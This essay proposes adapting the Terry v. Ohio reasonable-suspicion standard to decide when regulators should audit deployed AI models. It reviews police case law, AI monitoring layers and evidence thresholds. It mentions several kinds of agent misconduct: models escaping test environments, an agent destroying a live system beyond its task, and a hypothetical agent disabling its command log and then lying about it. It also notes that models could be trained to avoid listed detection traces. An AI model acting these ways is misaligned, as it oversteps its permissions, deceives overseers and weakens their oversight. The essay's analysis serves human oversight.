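# Reasonable suspicion as a threshold for auditing AI systems

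## What Terry v. Ohio decided and what reasonable suspicion means

Reasonable suspicion is the standard of evidence that police in the United States must meet before they may briefly detain someone. The standard goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). An officer's suspicion must rest on specific facts that the officer can state, and on rational inferences from those facts. A hunch is not enough. Arrests and full searches require probable cause, which is a higher standard.

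When an AI model already in use by customers, the public or a company's own staff sets off an alert, draws complaints or figures in an incident report, regulators and AI companies must decide whether to look deeper, and how far. A threshold modelled on reasonable suspicion would set how strong the stated facts must be to justify an inspection of a given depth. Police law has used such a rule for more than half a century, beginning with Terry v. Ohio, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a police stop in Cleveland.

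### The facts

At about 2:30 p.m. on October 31, 1963, a plainclothes detective named Martin McFadden noticed two men, John Terry and Richard Chilton, standing on a downtown corner. McFadden had been a policeman for 39 years and had patrolled that area for shoplifters and pickpockets for 30. He had never seen the men before and could not later say exactly what had caught his eye, but he testified that they "didn't look right to me at the time".

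That was a hunch, and McFadden only watched, as any bystander could have, from a store entrance 300 to 400 feet away. One man would walk down the street, look into a store window, go on a little, turn around, look into the same window again and return to talk with his companion. Then the companion would do the same. They made roughly a dozen trips between them. A third man, Katz, spoke with them briefly and left. After ten to twelve minutes of this, Terry and Chilton walked off the way Katz had gone.

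By now McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery and feared they had a gun. He caught up with all three outside another store, identified himself and asked their names. The men mumbled something. McFadden grabbed Terry, spun him round to face the others and patted down the outside of his clothes, where he felt a pistol. He ordered the men into the store, took a .38-calibre revolver from Terry's overcoat and found a second revolver on Chilton. He patted down Katz too, but felt no weapon and never reached under his outer clothes.

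Ohio charged Terry and Chilton with carrying concealed weapons, and their lawyer asked the trial court to exclude the guns as evidence. The prosecution replied that McFadden had found the guns while making a lawful arrest. The trial judge rejected this argument because McFadden had no probable cause to arrest anyone before the pat-down. He admitted the guns anyway, ruling that McFadden had good reason to question the men and to protect himself while doing so. Terry received a sentence of one to three years. Chilton died after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, so the Court reviewed only Terry's conviction.

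### How the Court reasoned

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". Defenders of what police called "stop and frisk" argued that it was too slight to need the same justification as an arrest. A New York court had described it as a minor inconvenience and a "petty indignity". Critics argued that the police may not compel anyone to do anything without probable cause. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for eight of the nine justices, took neither position.

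Warren wrote that an officer seizes a person whenever he restrains that person's freedom to walk away, and that feeling someone's clothes for weapons is a search. The Fourth Amendment therefore applied from the moment McFadden took hold of Terry. But Warren did not think it required probable cause. Police on the street have to act quickly on what they see, with no time to get a warrant, so he judged their conduct by the Amendment's general requirement of reasonableness. He took the test for reasonableness from *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a 1967 decision on official inspections of homes. Under that test, a court weighs the need for a search against the invasion it entails.

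Warren weighed the public interest in preventing and detecting crime, along with the officer's safety, against the burden on the person searched. Criminals had killed 57 American police officers in 1966, 55 of them with guns. But he also thought being searched must be "annoying, frightening, and perhaps humiliating". He concluded that an officer may search for weapons on less than probable cause, under two constraints.

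The officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion. A judge then asks whether the facts available at that moment would have led a person of reasonable caution to think the action appropriate. The officer's good faith is not enough, and finding a gun does not justify the search, because the officer did not know about it when he began. The facts McFadden observed met this test only in combination. People often stand on corners and look into shop windows, but he saw two men take turns looking into the same window about two dozen times in all and confer after every trip, which gave him reason to investigate.

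The other constraint concerns scope. A court must ask both whether the officer was justified at the start and whether what he did next stayed reasonably related to that justification. Only the danger of a hidden weapon justified McFadden's search, so he could look only for weapons. He kept to that limit by feeling the outside of the men's clothes and reaching inside only where he had felt a gun. Warren pointed to New York as a recent example of what happens without such a limit. The state's highest court had approved frisks in 1964 on the understanding that they were not searches. By 1967, in Warren's reading, it was allowing officers in serious cases to rummage through a person's belongings on mere suspicion, mainly because it had never treated the extent of a search as something to regulate.

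In Terry, the Court paired a lower standard of evidence with a narrower power, and neither makes sense without the other. Using the threshold in another field without the limit on scope goes beyond what the Court approved.

Warren was less confident about enforcement. Courts enforce the Fourth Amendment mainly by excluding evidence from criminal trials. He conceded that exclusion cannot deter officers who have no interest in prosecuting, and so would not stop the "wholesale harassment" that Black Americans in particular complained of. No opinion in the case mentioned that Terry and his companion were people of colour, according to a teaching text from Oxford University Press (2013).

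### The stop, the frisk and where the phrase came from

A stop is a brief detention to investigate, and a frisk is a pat-down for weapons. The Court in *Terry* ruled only on the frisk, though people often cite the case as authority for both. In a footnote, Warren wrote that the justices were not deciding whether police may detain someone for questioning on less than probable cause. He assumed that McFadden had not seized anyone until he laid hands on Terry. Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Place*, Brennan reminded his fellow justices of that footnote. The legal scholar Weisberg finds no comparable ambiguity in the majority opinions of the other famous criminal-procedure rulings of the period.

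Justice John Marshall Harlan joined the majority but thought its opinion left out a step. A frisk depends on a lawful stop, he argued, and the stop needs its own justification, an "articulable suspicion" of crime. Anyone can protect himself from a dangerous-looking stranger by keeping away, so an officer who searches the stranger for protection must first have a right to be in the encounter and to insist on it. Once the officer has articulable suspicion of a violent crime, Harlan would let the frisk follow automatically. Justice Byron White added that an officer may question anybody and, in circumstances like McFadden's, may briefly hold a person while asking, but the person need not answer. Refusing to answer is not grounds for arrest, though it may give the officer reason to keep watching.

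Warren's opinion does not use the words "reasonable suspicion". Among the *Terry* opinions, only the dissent does, as an example of loose language. A New York statute of 1964 had already allowed police to stop a person whom an officer "reasonably suspects" of a serious crime, and the wording survives in *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 140.50*. *All of the Mysticism of Police Expertise* (2012) traces how events in New York anticipated and influenced the national ruling. Opponents had also noticed the phrase before the ruling. The longest section of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Sibron v. NYS Brief Amicus Curiae*, filed before *Terry* was decided, is titled "The Deceptive Allure of 'Reasonable Suspicion'".

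In *Sibron v. New York*, decided on the same day as *Terry*, Justice Harlan read *Terry* as allowing a stop on "reasonable suspicion" and accepted New York's wording as an adequate general formula. An officer had watched Sibron talk with known drug addicts over eight hours, then searched him and found heroin. Harlan agreed with the majority that Sibron's conviction had to be overturned. He wrote that the company a person keeps may add to suspicion, but something in the person's own conduct or surroundings must point to a particular crime.

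Later majorities adopted this reading. In *Adams v. Williams* (1972) the U.S. Supreme Court described a brief stop as an "intermediate response" open to an officer who lacks probable cause. To frisk the suspect, the officer must be entitled to make the stop and must also have reason to believe that the suspect is armed and dangerous. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979) a unanimous Court required officers to have "a reasonable suspicion, based on objective facts" before making a stop. Two El Paso officers had stopped a man in an alley because the situation "looked suspicious", but they could name no fact that made it so. The Court overturned the man's conviction for refusing to identify himself, for which a Texas court had fined him $45.

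### Douglas's dissent

Justice William O. Douglas dissented alone. He agreed that McFadden had seized and searched Terry, and therefore thought the Constitution required probable cause. He noted that probable cause can also concern a crime that someone is about to commit, so the standard did not require police to wait for a robbery. But the crime in question was carrying a concealed weapon, and McFadden had no probable cause to believe Terry was committing it, so a judge would have had no authority to issue a warrant. Douglas concluded that the Court had given police more power to search than a judge has to authorise a search.

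Douglas supported this with history. The Fourth Amendment was a reaction against general warrants, which left the suspect's name blank and let British officials in the colonies arrest and search on suspicion. Early American courts had held that even a "strong reason to suspect" could not support an arrest warrant. The new standard had no decided cases behind it, unlike probable cause, which had a long record of them. Douglas called the change "a long step down the totalitarian path" and said that if the people wanted it, they should make it by constitutional amendment.

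Warren's reply to the point about judges was essentially that there had been no time to find one. That is a fair answer on the facts of *Terry*, but it is weaker when the investigator can wait. Most decisions about inspecting software allow hours or days, so an AI rule that let an inspector act on suspicion alone, without prior approval, would need some other answer to Douglas's objection.

Scholars still disagree about whether the Court chose well. Hutchins, in *Stop Terry*, describes the decision as a retreat from a clear rule that the Court had applied consistently until 1968. Katz cites Gregory Williams, who argued in 1991 that the compromise was right when the Court made it but that later decisions weakened it. If Williams is right, the threshold itself is less of a danger than what courts and police later accept as meeting it.

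### The order of standards

Reasonable suspicion has a place in a longer series of standards, each of which permits something different.

| Standard | What it requires | What it permits in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch | A feeling without stated facts behind it | Watching in public; asking questions that the person may ignore |
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that the officer can state, and rational inferences from them | A brief forcible stop; a pat-down for weapons if the facts also suggest that the person is armed and dangerous |
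| Probable cause | Facts that would lead a prudent person to believe that a particular person has committed or is committing a crime | An arrest; a full search of the person under arrest; a warrant |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Proof that a claim is more likely true than false | Judgment against the defendant in most civil cases |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Proof that leaves no reasonable doubt of guilt | A criminal conviction |

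Reasonable suspicion and probable cause limit how far an investigation may go, and courts use other standards, such as preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, to decide the case. A threshold for auditing an AI model is a rule about investigation, so an auditor who met it would show only that the model deserved a closer look.

Some states divide the lower end of the scale more finely. Under New York's *People v. De Bour* (1976), an officer needs an objective, credible reason even to approach a person and ask for information. More pointed questioning requires a "founded suspicion" of crime, and a forcible stop requires reasonable suspicion. *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing* (Mejia, 2026) quotes the state's highest court as calling this scheme more protective than *Terry*. Other states recognise versions of three levels (voluntary encounters, investigative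 detentions and arrests), and some set out no levels. Graded suspicion doesn't require a particular number of levels, so the designer of an audit rule can match them to the inspection steps that auditors use.

### What auditing a deployed model involves

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer (the company that builds and offers the model) sets by training on data. An evaluation tests what the model can do or tends to do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. An audit is a broader check of the model, its behaviour and how the developer built it against criteria fixed in advance, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues for government-mandated audits that cover the data, the model and its deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,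 2026) focuses on the company and covers outside assessment of its safety and security practices.

How much an auditor can learn depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor chooses the model's inputs and reads its outputs but can't see what produces them. Deeper access may include internal documents, usage records, training data and finally the weights. Each step takes more expert time and exposes more of what the developer wants to keep from competitors and what users want to keep private. Those interests would replace personal security in Warren's balancing test, since a model has no liberty of its own to lose.

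Public inspectors cannot examine everything in depth. The main US government body for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts its budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. The number of warning signs may also grow quickly. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report to the federal government within 72 hours when a model escapes from its test environment. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post about the bill on the forum LessWrong, argues that no networked environment is ever truly secure, so such reports could become routine. Most would presumably describe something minor, although little public data exists to confirm this. An agency in that position needs a way to choose which reports to pursue.

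Existing rules do not set a threshold for auditing a particular AI model. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. These criteria determine which companies the law covers, but an inspector cannot use them to tell whether a particular model has started to behave strangely. Unstated criteria create a different problem. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A developer then cannot respond to the evidence against its model because it does not know what that evidence is. Under *Terry*'s standard, officials would need facts they could state, which would at least give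 the developer something to contest.

No published proposal appears to apply *Terry* by name to AI audits. Legal scholars writing about the doctrine and AI have mostly asked when the police may suspect a person because of an algorithm's prediction. Barrett, in *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, warns that predictive policing at the US border could dilute the reasonable suspicion standard. Berman, in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, asks whether police may search a car because a computer model with 80 percent accuracy predicts that it is carrying drugs. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) applies a legal standard to AI systems themselves, but that standard concerns how a system should behave, not how much evidence should justify an inspection. Anyone who wants a reasonable-suspicion threshold for audits has to build it mainly from the tests that courts have developed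 for police stops and the inspection powers that AI regulators already hold.

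## Which signals from a deployed model would count as suspicion

Courts decide case by case, rather than from a fixed list, which observations can support a stop. An inspector of AI models would face the same task with anomaly signals. An anomaly signal is any observation that a model may be behaving outside what its developer expected or claimed. These signals come from automated monitoring, users, employees, outside researchers, incident reports and measurements taken after an update.

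Under the police cases, a signal counts only if it is specific about what happened, it is attributable to the model in question, and an inspector can check it. Police suspect people of crimes, so an audit rule would need its own list of what a model can be suspected of, such as breaking a law or contradicting its developer's published safety claims.

### Monitoring alerts and the whole picture

*United States v. Cortez* (1981), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, concerned a stop based partly on footprints. Border Patrol officers in Arizona had found the tracks of groups of 8 to 20 people who walked from Mexico to the same point on a remote highway. Each group's tracks included a V-shaped shoe print, which the officers took to be the guide's. They inferred from the dates and the weather that the guide travelled on clear nights around weekends and reached the road between 2 and 6 a.m.

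On such a night in January 1977, two officers parked 27 miles east of the pickup point. They expected a vehicle large enough to carry a group to pass them going west and return about an hour and a half later. Fifteen to twenty vehicles went west. Two were of the right type, and one of those came back on time. The officers stopped it and found the guide, with six people in the back who had entered the country illegally.

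The Court upheld the stop. It said that officers must consider "the whole picture" and have, on that basis, a "particularized and objective basis" for suspecting the person they stop. It also helped that the officers had decided beforehand what they were looking for, because a match with a prediction is better evidence than an oddity that someone notices afterwards. An inspector could likewise write down in advance which pattern of alerts would justify a closer look.

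In *U.S. v. Arvizu* (2002), the first clue was an automatic alert from a magnetic sensor, which detected a vehicle on a back road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint. The alert came just as agents were leaving for a shift change. An agent drove out and met a minivan, whose driver slowed sharply and would not look at him. The children in the back sat with their knees unusually high, as if their feet were resting on cargo, and later waved at him in an odd, mechanical way for several minutes. The van then turned off at the last place it could to avoid the checkpoint.

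The Ninth Circuit had taken these observations one at a time and given several no weight because each had an innocent explanation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, rejecting this "divide-and-conquer analysis" and holding that an officer need not rule out innocence before making a stop. The Ninth Circuit (2026) now applies the same rule.

AI companies monitor their own deployed models, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes several layers of this monitoring. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and harmful, screen a model's inputs and outputs. Slower classifiers re-examine the exchanges that the fast ones flag, and other monitors periodically review stored logs. An alert from any of these is specific when it includes the exchange that triggered it and the rule that the exchange seems to break.

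Attributing an error to the model is harder, because the fault may lie elsewhere in the system. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) and divided a working system into five layers: data preparation, the model's own processing, the planning and tool use of AI agents, the servers, and the application that people use. An error can start in one layer and show up in another. For example, a model that answers from retrieved documents may give a wrong answer because the search step fetched the wrong document.

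An inspector can attribute an alert to the model only if someone kept a record of the model version and of the steps before the answer. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not support this kind of tracing, and that logging what users type raises privacy concerns.

### Shifts in behaviour after an update

Facts that are innocent on their own can together justify suspicion. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), federal drug agents stopped a man at Honolulu airport. He had paid $2,100 for two tickets from a roll of $20 bills and seemed to be travelling under a false name. He had flown to Miami, a 20-hour round trip, and stayed only 48 hours. He looked nervous and had checked no luggage. The appeals court required at least one fact pointing to ongoing crime before it would consider the others. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to split the evidence this way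 and looked instead to "the degree of suspicion that attaches to particular types of noncriminal acts".

Changes in a model after an update are often more suspicious together than individually. For example, a coding model might start to take more steps per task, open files it does not need and write shorter explanations of its work. A developer could explain each change as a side effect of ordinary improvement, but together they might suggest that the model is doing things its users have not asked for.

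The Court had set a limit on such reasoning in an earlier airport case, *Reid v. Georgia*. It held that arriving early in the morning from a city known for drugs, without checked luggage, described "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". Similarly, almost any model update changes some test scores, so a shift should count only when it is larger or stranger than those ordinary updates produce. The shift is specific if someone ran the same tests under the same settings before and after the update. It is attributable if the developer changed the model but not the surrounding software. An inspector can check it as long as the old version can still be run.

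The drug agents in *Sokolow* also had a profile of the typical courier. The majority held that facts carry the same weight when they appear in a profile, provided the agent can state them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought that applying a formula mechanically would dull an officer's judgement. He added that couriers would change their behaviour once they knew the profile.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) offers something close to a profile of AI systems that operate outside human control. It lists 12 observable traces and rates each for how feasible it is to collect and how much it helps detection. Doing far more than a task requires rates high on both. Activity at a pace no human could sustain rates low for detection because it is easy to mimic. Marshall's point about couriers also applies to such a list, since a developer could train a model to avoid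 leaving the listed traces without fixing the underlying problem.

### Whistleblower reports and user complaints

The Supreme Court has decided several cases about anonymous tips. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told police that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment at a certain time in a brown Plymouth with a broken taillight, drive to a particular motel and have cocaine with her. Officers found the car, saw a woman get into it and followed her along the direct route to the motel. They stopped her just before she reached it.

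The Court said that the tip would not have been enough by itself, but that the officers had confirmed enough of it. The less reliable a tip is, the more additional information the police need. The Court gave little weight to the caller's description of the car, which anyone could have seen, and more to the prediction of what White would do next, which suggested inside knowledge. The majority called it a close case. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that a neighbour with a grudge could easily know when someone leaves home and where she goes.

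Ten years later the Court was stricter in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him there, searched him and found a gun. The Court unanimously held the search unlawful because a tip has to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality". The caller's description helped the police find the right person but gave them no reason to believe the caller knew about a hidden weapon.

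A whistleblower's report from inside an AI company resembles the caller's tip in *White*, because its value lies in details outsiders cannot know. Suppose an employee reports that the company concealed a failed safety test. Naming the model and its release date adds nothing, since both are public. The report becomes specific when the employee identifies the failed test and its result, and attributable when the employee names the model version. An inspector can check the report if the employee gives the title of the document containing the result, or correctly predicts that the company will soon withdraw a particular feature.

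Stevens's objection still applies here, because a former employee with a grudge may know the release schedule and invent the rest. An audit rule should therefore follow *J.L.* and require confirmation of a detail that bears on the alleged fault. It could require less when employees give their names, since the Court noted that a known informant's reputation can be assessed and that the informant can be held responsible for a false report.

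Users, by contrast, see the model's behaviour for themselves. The closest police case is *Navarette v. California*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2014. A woman called 911 to report that a silver Ford pickup had run her off the road, and she gave its licence plate. About 18 minutes later, police found the truck roughly 19 miles further south.

The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the call was anonymous and still upheld the stop. The caller had witnessed the event and reported it almost at once, and the Court thought that someone making a false report would hesitate to use the emergency line. The vote was 5 to 4, according to SCOTUSblog (2014), and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the dissent.

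A complaint with the same strengths would include the full conversation, the time, the product and, if the user can see it, the model version. Bollinger and colleagues rate such transcripts high for both feasibility and value. They cite the Loss of Control Observatory, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience project that has documented hundreds of incidents from conversations users shared publicly. But a user can edit a transcript or leave out the instruction that provoked the answer. An inspector can check for this by comparing the transcript with the developer's log of the same session. The inspector needs to confirm the reported exchange, not only that the session took place. In *J.L.*, finding a man in a plaid shirt was not enough to corroborate the tip that he had a gun.

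### Incident reports and the limits of location

In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), police drove into a part of Chicago known for drug dealing, and a man holding an opaque bag looked at them and ran. The Supreme Court held that presence in a high-crime area does not justify a stop by itself, but that officers may take the area into account. Together with the man's unprovoked flight, it was enough. Four justices thought the evidence was too thin, and Justice Stevens listed innocent reasons for running, such as catching a bus or getting out of the rain. All nine declined to adopt a rule that flight is always enough for a stop or that it never is.

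A model's "location" is the setting in which people use it and the family of models it belongs to. An incident report about one model is direct evidence about that model but only context for related and competing models. Bollinger and colleagues recount that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. The incident gives an inspector good reason to examine that agent. It does not create suspicion of every coding agent with similar permissions, though it would add weight to a separate complaint about one of them.

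An incident report is specific when it describes the action that caused the harm. To use it as evidence against a second model, an inspector would have to show from technical records that both models share the suspected cause, such as the same underlying weights. The number of reports is a poor basis for suspicion because laws define incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a serious incident centres on harm that has already occurred, whereas California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The same event might therefore be reported in California but not in the EU.

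The nearest equivalent of flight would be behaviour that hides the model from observation, such as switching off a log. *Wardlow* also repeats an older rule that refusing to cooperate with police does not justify a stop. By analogy, a developer would not create suspicion merely by declining a voluntary request for documents.

### Researchers' findings and common-sense inference

*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) concerned how much an officer may infer from the facts he has. A deputy checked a pickup truck's licence plate and learned from a state database that the owner's driving licence had been revoked. He had seen no traffic offence and did not try to see who was driving. He assumed, correctly, that it was the owner and stopped the truck. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one, reasoning that common sense suggests a car's owner is probably its driver, and that an officer may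 act on that unless he has information to the contrary.

An inspector would have to draw a similar inference from the findings of outside researchers. Suppose a university team tests a named version of a model through the same service that customers use, and shows that a certain phrasing gets it to explain how to break into a bank's network. An inspector could reasonably infer that this version behaves the same way in other products. The developer could rebut the inference by showing that it has since replaced that version, or that a product's filter blocks those requests. If the researchers publish their prompts and the number of attempts, the finding is specific and another team can check it by rerunning the prompts.

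Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result in *Glover* but was warier of relying on common sense, since most people have no idea how often drivers who have lost their licences continue to drive. She joined the majority because Kansas almost always revokes licences for serious or repeated driving offences, so the owner had already shown that he was willing to break the rules. She would have viewed the case differently if the state had only suspended his licence, which it also does for unpaid parking tickets.

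Her caution applies even more to AI, since hardly anyone has reliable intuitions about how a language model will behave in a new setting. An inspector can reasonably assume that the same software does the same thing under the same conditions. But the inspector should have evidence before inferring from a model's behaviour in an artificial test that it will cause trouble in ordinary use.

### The same complaint in three versions

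In a hypothetical example of how the rules work together, a user at an accounting firm complains to a regulator about a coding agent.

In the weakest version, the user writes that the agent has "seemed sneaky" since its last update and is probably hiding something. This is a hunch. Adding the correct product name, version number and date of the update does not improve it, because these details identify the model without giving any evidence of concealment. That was the defect in *J.L.*

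In the next version, the user attaches a transcript with a session number. It shows that the agent, asked to repair a payroll program, switched off the log of its commands and then stated in its summary that it had changed no settings. The transcript raises the complaint to reasonable suspicion because it describes a particular act and a false statement about it, it comes from someone who was there, and the developer can look up the session. Innocent explanations are still possible, since the user may have edited the text or the firm's hidden instructions may have told the agent to turn the log off.

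The strongest complaint also includes a test by an outside laboratory, which gave the same task to the same version of the model from a new account with no other instructions. The agent switched off the log and denied it in 9 of 20 attempts. This test brings the complaint close to probable cause, because neither an edited transcript nor the firm's instructions can explain the result. A prudent person could believe that the model itself conceals what it does. The developer might still show that the laboratory set up the task badly, so the matter is not yet proved.

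### Whether a machine's alert can be a stated fact

The sensor in *Arvizu* registered a passing vehicle, and the database in *Glover* contained a record of a revoked licence. In both cases a person judged that the information was grounds for suspicion. Many AI monitors automate this judgment by scoring how likely an exchange is to be harmful. Legal scholars, including Michael Rich and Andrew Ferguson, have written about whether software can supply suspicion in this way.

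The objection starts from *Terry*, which requires facts that an officer can state. An officer who has only a score cannot explain what it rests on, so a judge has nothing to examine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Glover* supports this objection. She complained that the stop rested on one key fact and insisted that suspicion must concern the particular person and draw on an officer's experience. A classifier flags an exchange because it resembles earlier harmful ones, which looks more like suspicion of a class than of an individual.

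Defenders of automated alerts can reply that the monitor's measured error rate is a fact that an inspector can state. Kagan's opinion in *Glover* gives them some support. She compared the database hit to the alert of a trained drug-detection dog, which a defendant may always challenge in court. She would let defendants introduce hit rates, meaning how often such stops find an unlicensed driver, and thought a low enough rate could defeat the suspicion. Defenders can answer the complaint about classes by citing the *Glover* majority, which accepted that officers may rely on probabilities. An inspector could say, for instance, that staff confirmed a third of a random sample of this monitor's alerts on this product, although turning that into a probability for a new case takes further steps.

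An audit rule should require a statement vouching for the figure from someone who knows how the monitor has performed. At the oral argument in *Glover*, several justices asked whether the officer should have to testify that a database hit is a good enough sign of the offence, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Impressions from the oral argument in Kansas v. Glover*. The majority relied on common sense instead of testimony, but there is no comparable common sense about AI classifiers.

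The reply is sound in principle, but the figures are mostly missing. Among the sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. An error rate from a controlled test may not hold with real users. Until a monitor has a record from live use, its alert is better treated as a reason to ask the developer for the exchange that triggered it than as a fact that supports an inspection.

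Low error rates would not remove the effect of uneven monitoring. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in *Glover*, told the Court that police use automated licence-plate readers more widely in disadvantaged communities, so stops based on them would fall unfairly on those communities. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors its models closely will produce more alerts than one that hardly monitors them, so a rule that simply counted alerts would penalise careful developers.

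### Combining signals from different sources

Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That figure may not apply to dangerous behaviour by a model, but it is a reason not to base an audit rule on alerts alone.

The officers in *Cortez* could put the whole picture together because they had all the clues. Sidhu and colleagues observe, however, that signs of an AI incident may be spread among partner companies, cloud providers and the businesses that build products on a model, none of which sees everything. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and found that no single institution brings together the relevant kinds of evidence, which include network traffic, billing records, purchasing documents and the model's outputs. They propose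 an international monitoring body, independent of the developers, and formal arrangements for infrastructure companies to share data with it. They call their framework exploratory and say that nobody has validated it against a real loss of control, because no such case has been confirmed.

Whoever combines the signals must also avoid counting one event several times. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many. The problem is worse when sources copy each other. The OECD's incident monitor draws on news coverage, and other public databases accept submissions from anyone, so a complaint, a news story and two database entries may all describe the same conversation. In *White*, the tip gained weight because the police made their own observations. Four reports of one conversation should count as one until somebody independently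 checks what happened in it.

Weak signals are also easy to lose. Sidhu and colleagues note that large numbers of alerts heavily burden the staff who sort them, and sorting means discarding most of what looks harmless. Other high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but no widely adopted system does this for AI. The Arizona officers recognised the guide's habits only because they had tracked footprints over two months, and they could have learned very little from any single set.

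## How strong the suspicion must be, in numbers

An inspector who has gathered the alerts, complaints and reports about a model must still decide whether they justify an inspection. The police cases give little guidance, because courts have never fixed a percentage for reasonable suspicion. An audit rule can be more definite. The inspector can use probability theory to work out how much a signal should raise suspicion, then decide whether that suspicion justifies a particular inspection step by weighing the downsides of taking the step against those of skipping it.

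### Why courts decline to give a number

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court held that probable cause cannot be defined exactly or expressed as a percentage, because the standard is a matter of probabilities and turns on all the circumstances of a case. In *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*, Kerr (2011) says this explains nothing, since a standard that deals with probabilities is the kind that one might quantify. He agrees with the Court's conclusion, but for a different reason.

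Kerr's argument concerns what a judge sees. When police apply for a search warrant, they submit a sworn statement of the steps that produced evidence. They generally leave out steps that produced nothing, and they always leave out steps they never tried. Kerr imagines a reliable study showing that 60% of Harvard dormitory rooms contain marijuana. If the police ask to search one room and offer only the study as evidence, the chance of finding marijuana appears to be 60%. But suppose they also ran an undercover investigation that implicated half the rooms, not including this one. If 90% of the implicated rooms contain marijuana, only 30% of the others can, because the average is 60%. Suppose the police also own a cheap and accurate marijuana detector and chose not to use it here.

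A judge applying a verbal standard will probably feel that something is missing and want to know why the police picked this room. Kerr fears that a judge with a numerical cutoff of, say, 47% would see that 60% exceeds it and sign the warrant. He cites research on anchoring, people's tendency to base an estimate on whatever number they have just seen.

Goldberg argues for putting a number on probable cause. Police increasingly rely on tests, such as drug-sniffing dogs, facial recognition and DNA matches, instead of their own observations. These tests have measurable error rates, but a judge who has no figure for probable cause cannot tell which rates are too high. Automated monitors of AI models raise the same problem. Judge Richard Posner wrote that numerical estimates help in investment and scientific research but probably not in a jury room. Dividing a limited inspection budget among many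 suspect models is much closer to investment.

Kerr's objection still matters for AI, because an official who wants to open an inspection could report the one test that a model failed and omit the many it passed. To prevent this, a request for an inspection should list every test run on the model, including those it passed, as well as any obvious test that nobody tried.

### The numbers judges give

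In 1981 the law professor C.M.A. McCauliff asked every federal district and appeals judge and the justices of the Supreme Court to express nine legal standards as percentages of certainty. McCauliff (1982) reports in *Burdens of Proof* that 195 judges returned the questionnaire. The 164 who answered for reasonable suspicion gave an average of 29.59%, and the 166 who answered for probable cause gave an average of 44.52%. Preponderance of the evidence averaged 55.33% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt 90.28%, so the averages follow the legal order of the standards.

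Individual judges' figures for probable cause ran from 10% to 90%. The judges also put "reasonable cause" about four percentage points below probable cause, although the Supreme Court treats the two as the same. One judge gave no figure for reasonable suspicion because he had "never heard of this one", although *Terry* had been decided 13 years earlier. Several others wrote that the standards call for judgements of quality, which percentages misrepresent.

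*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes a later survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, conducted at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. On average, the judges put reasonable suspicion at 42.1% and probable cause at 49.7%. The standard deviation for reasonable suspicion was 22.5 percentage points, so answers of 20% and 65% were both within about one standard deviation of the average. The researchers surveyed whoever attended the conferences, so the 12-point rise in the average for reasonable suspicion since McCauliff's survey may reflect a different group of judges.

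Judges occasionally give a figure when deciding a case. *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses an opinion in which federal appeals judge Danny Boggs put probable cause at roughly a 5 to 10 percent chance of finding evidence. His figure is far below the average that McCauliff's judges gave for reasonable suspicion, even though reasonable suspicion is the weaker standard. An AI regulator who adopted the words "reasonable suspicion" without a number could expect its own staff to disagree about as much as these judges do.

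### How often police find what they suspected

Besides surveys of what judges say the standard means, there are hit rates, which show how often the police turn out to be right. In her decision in the class action *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, Judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) reported that New York City police made more than 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012 and frisked the person in 52% of them. A frisk requires reasonable suspicion that the person is armed, yet officers found a weapon in only 1.5% of the 2.3 million frisks. Six percent of stops led to an arrest and another 6% to a summons. In the remaining 88%, the police took no further action.

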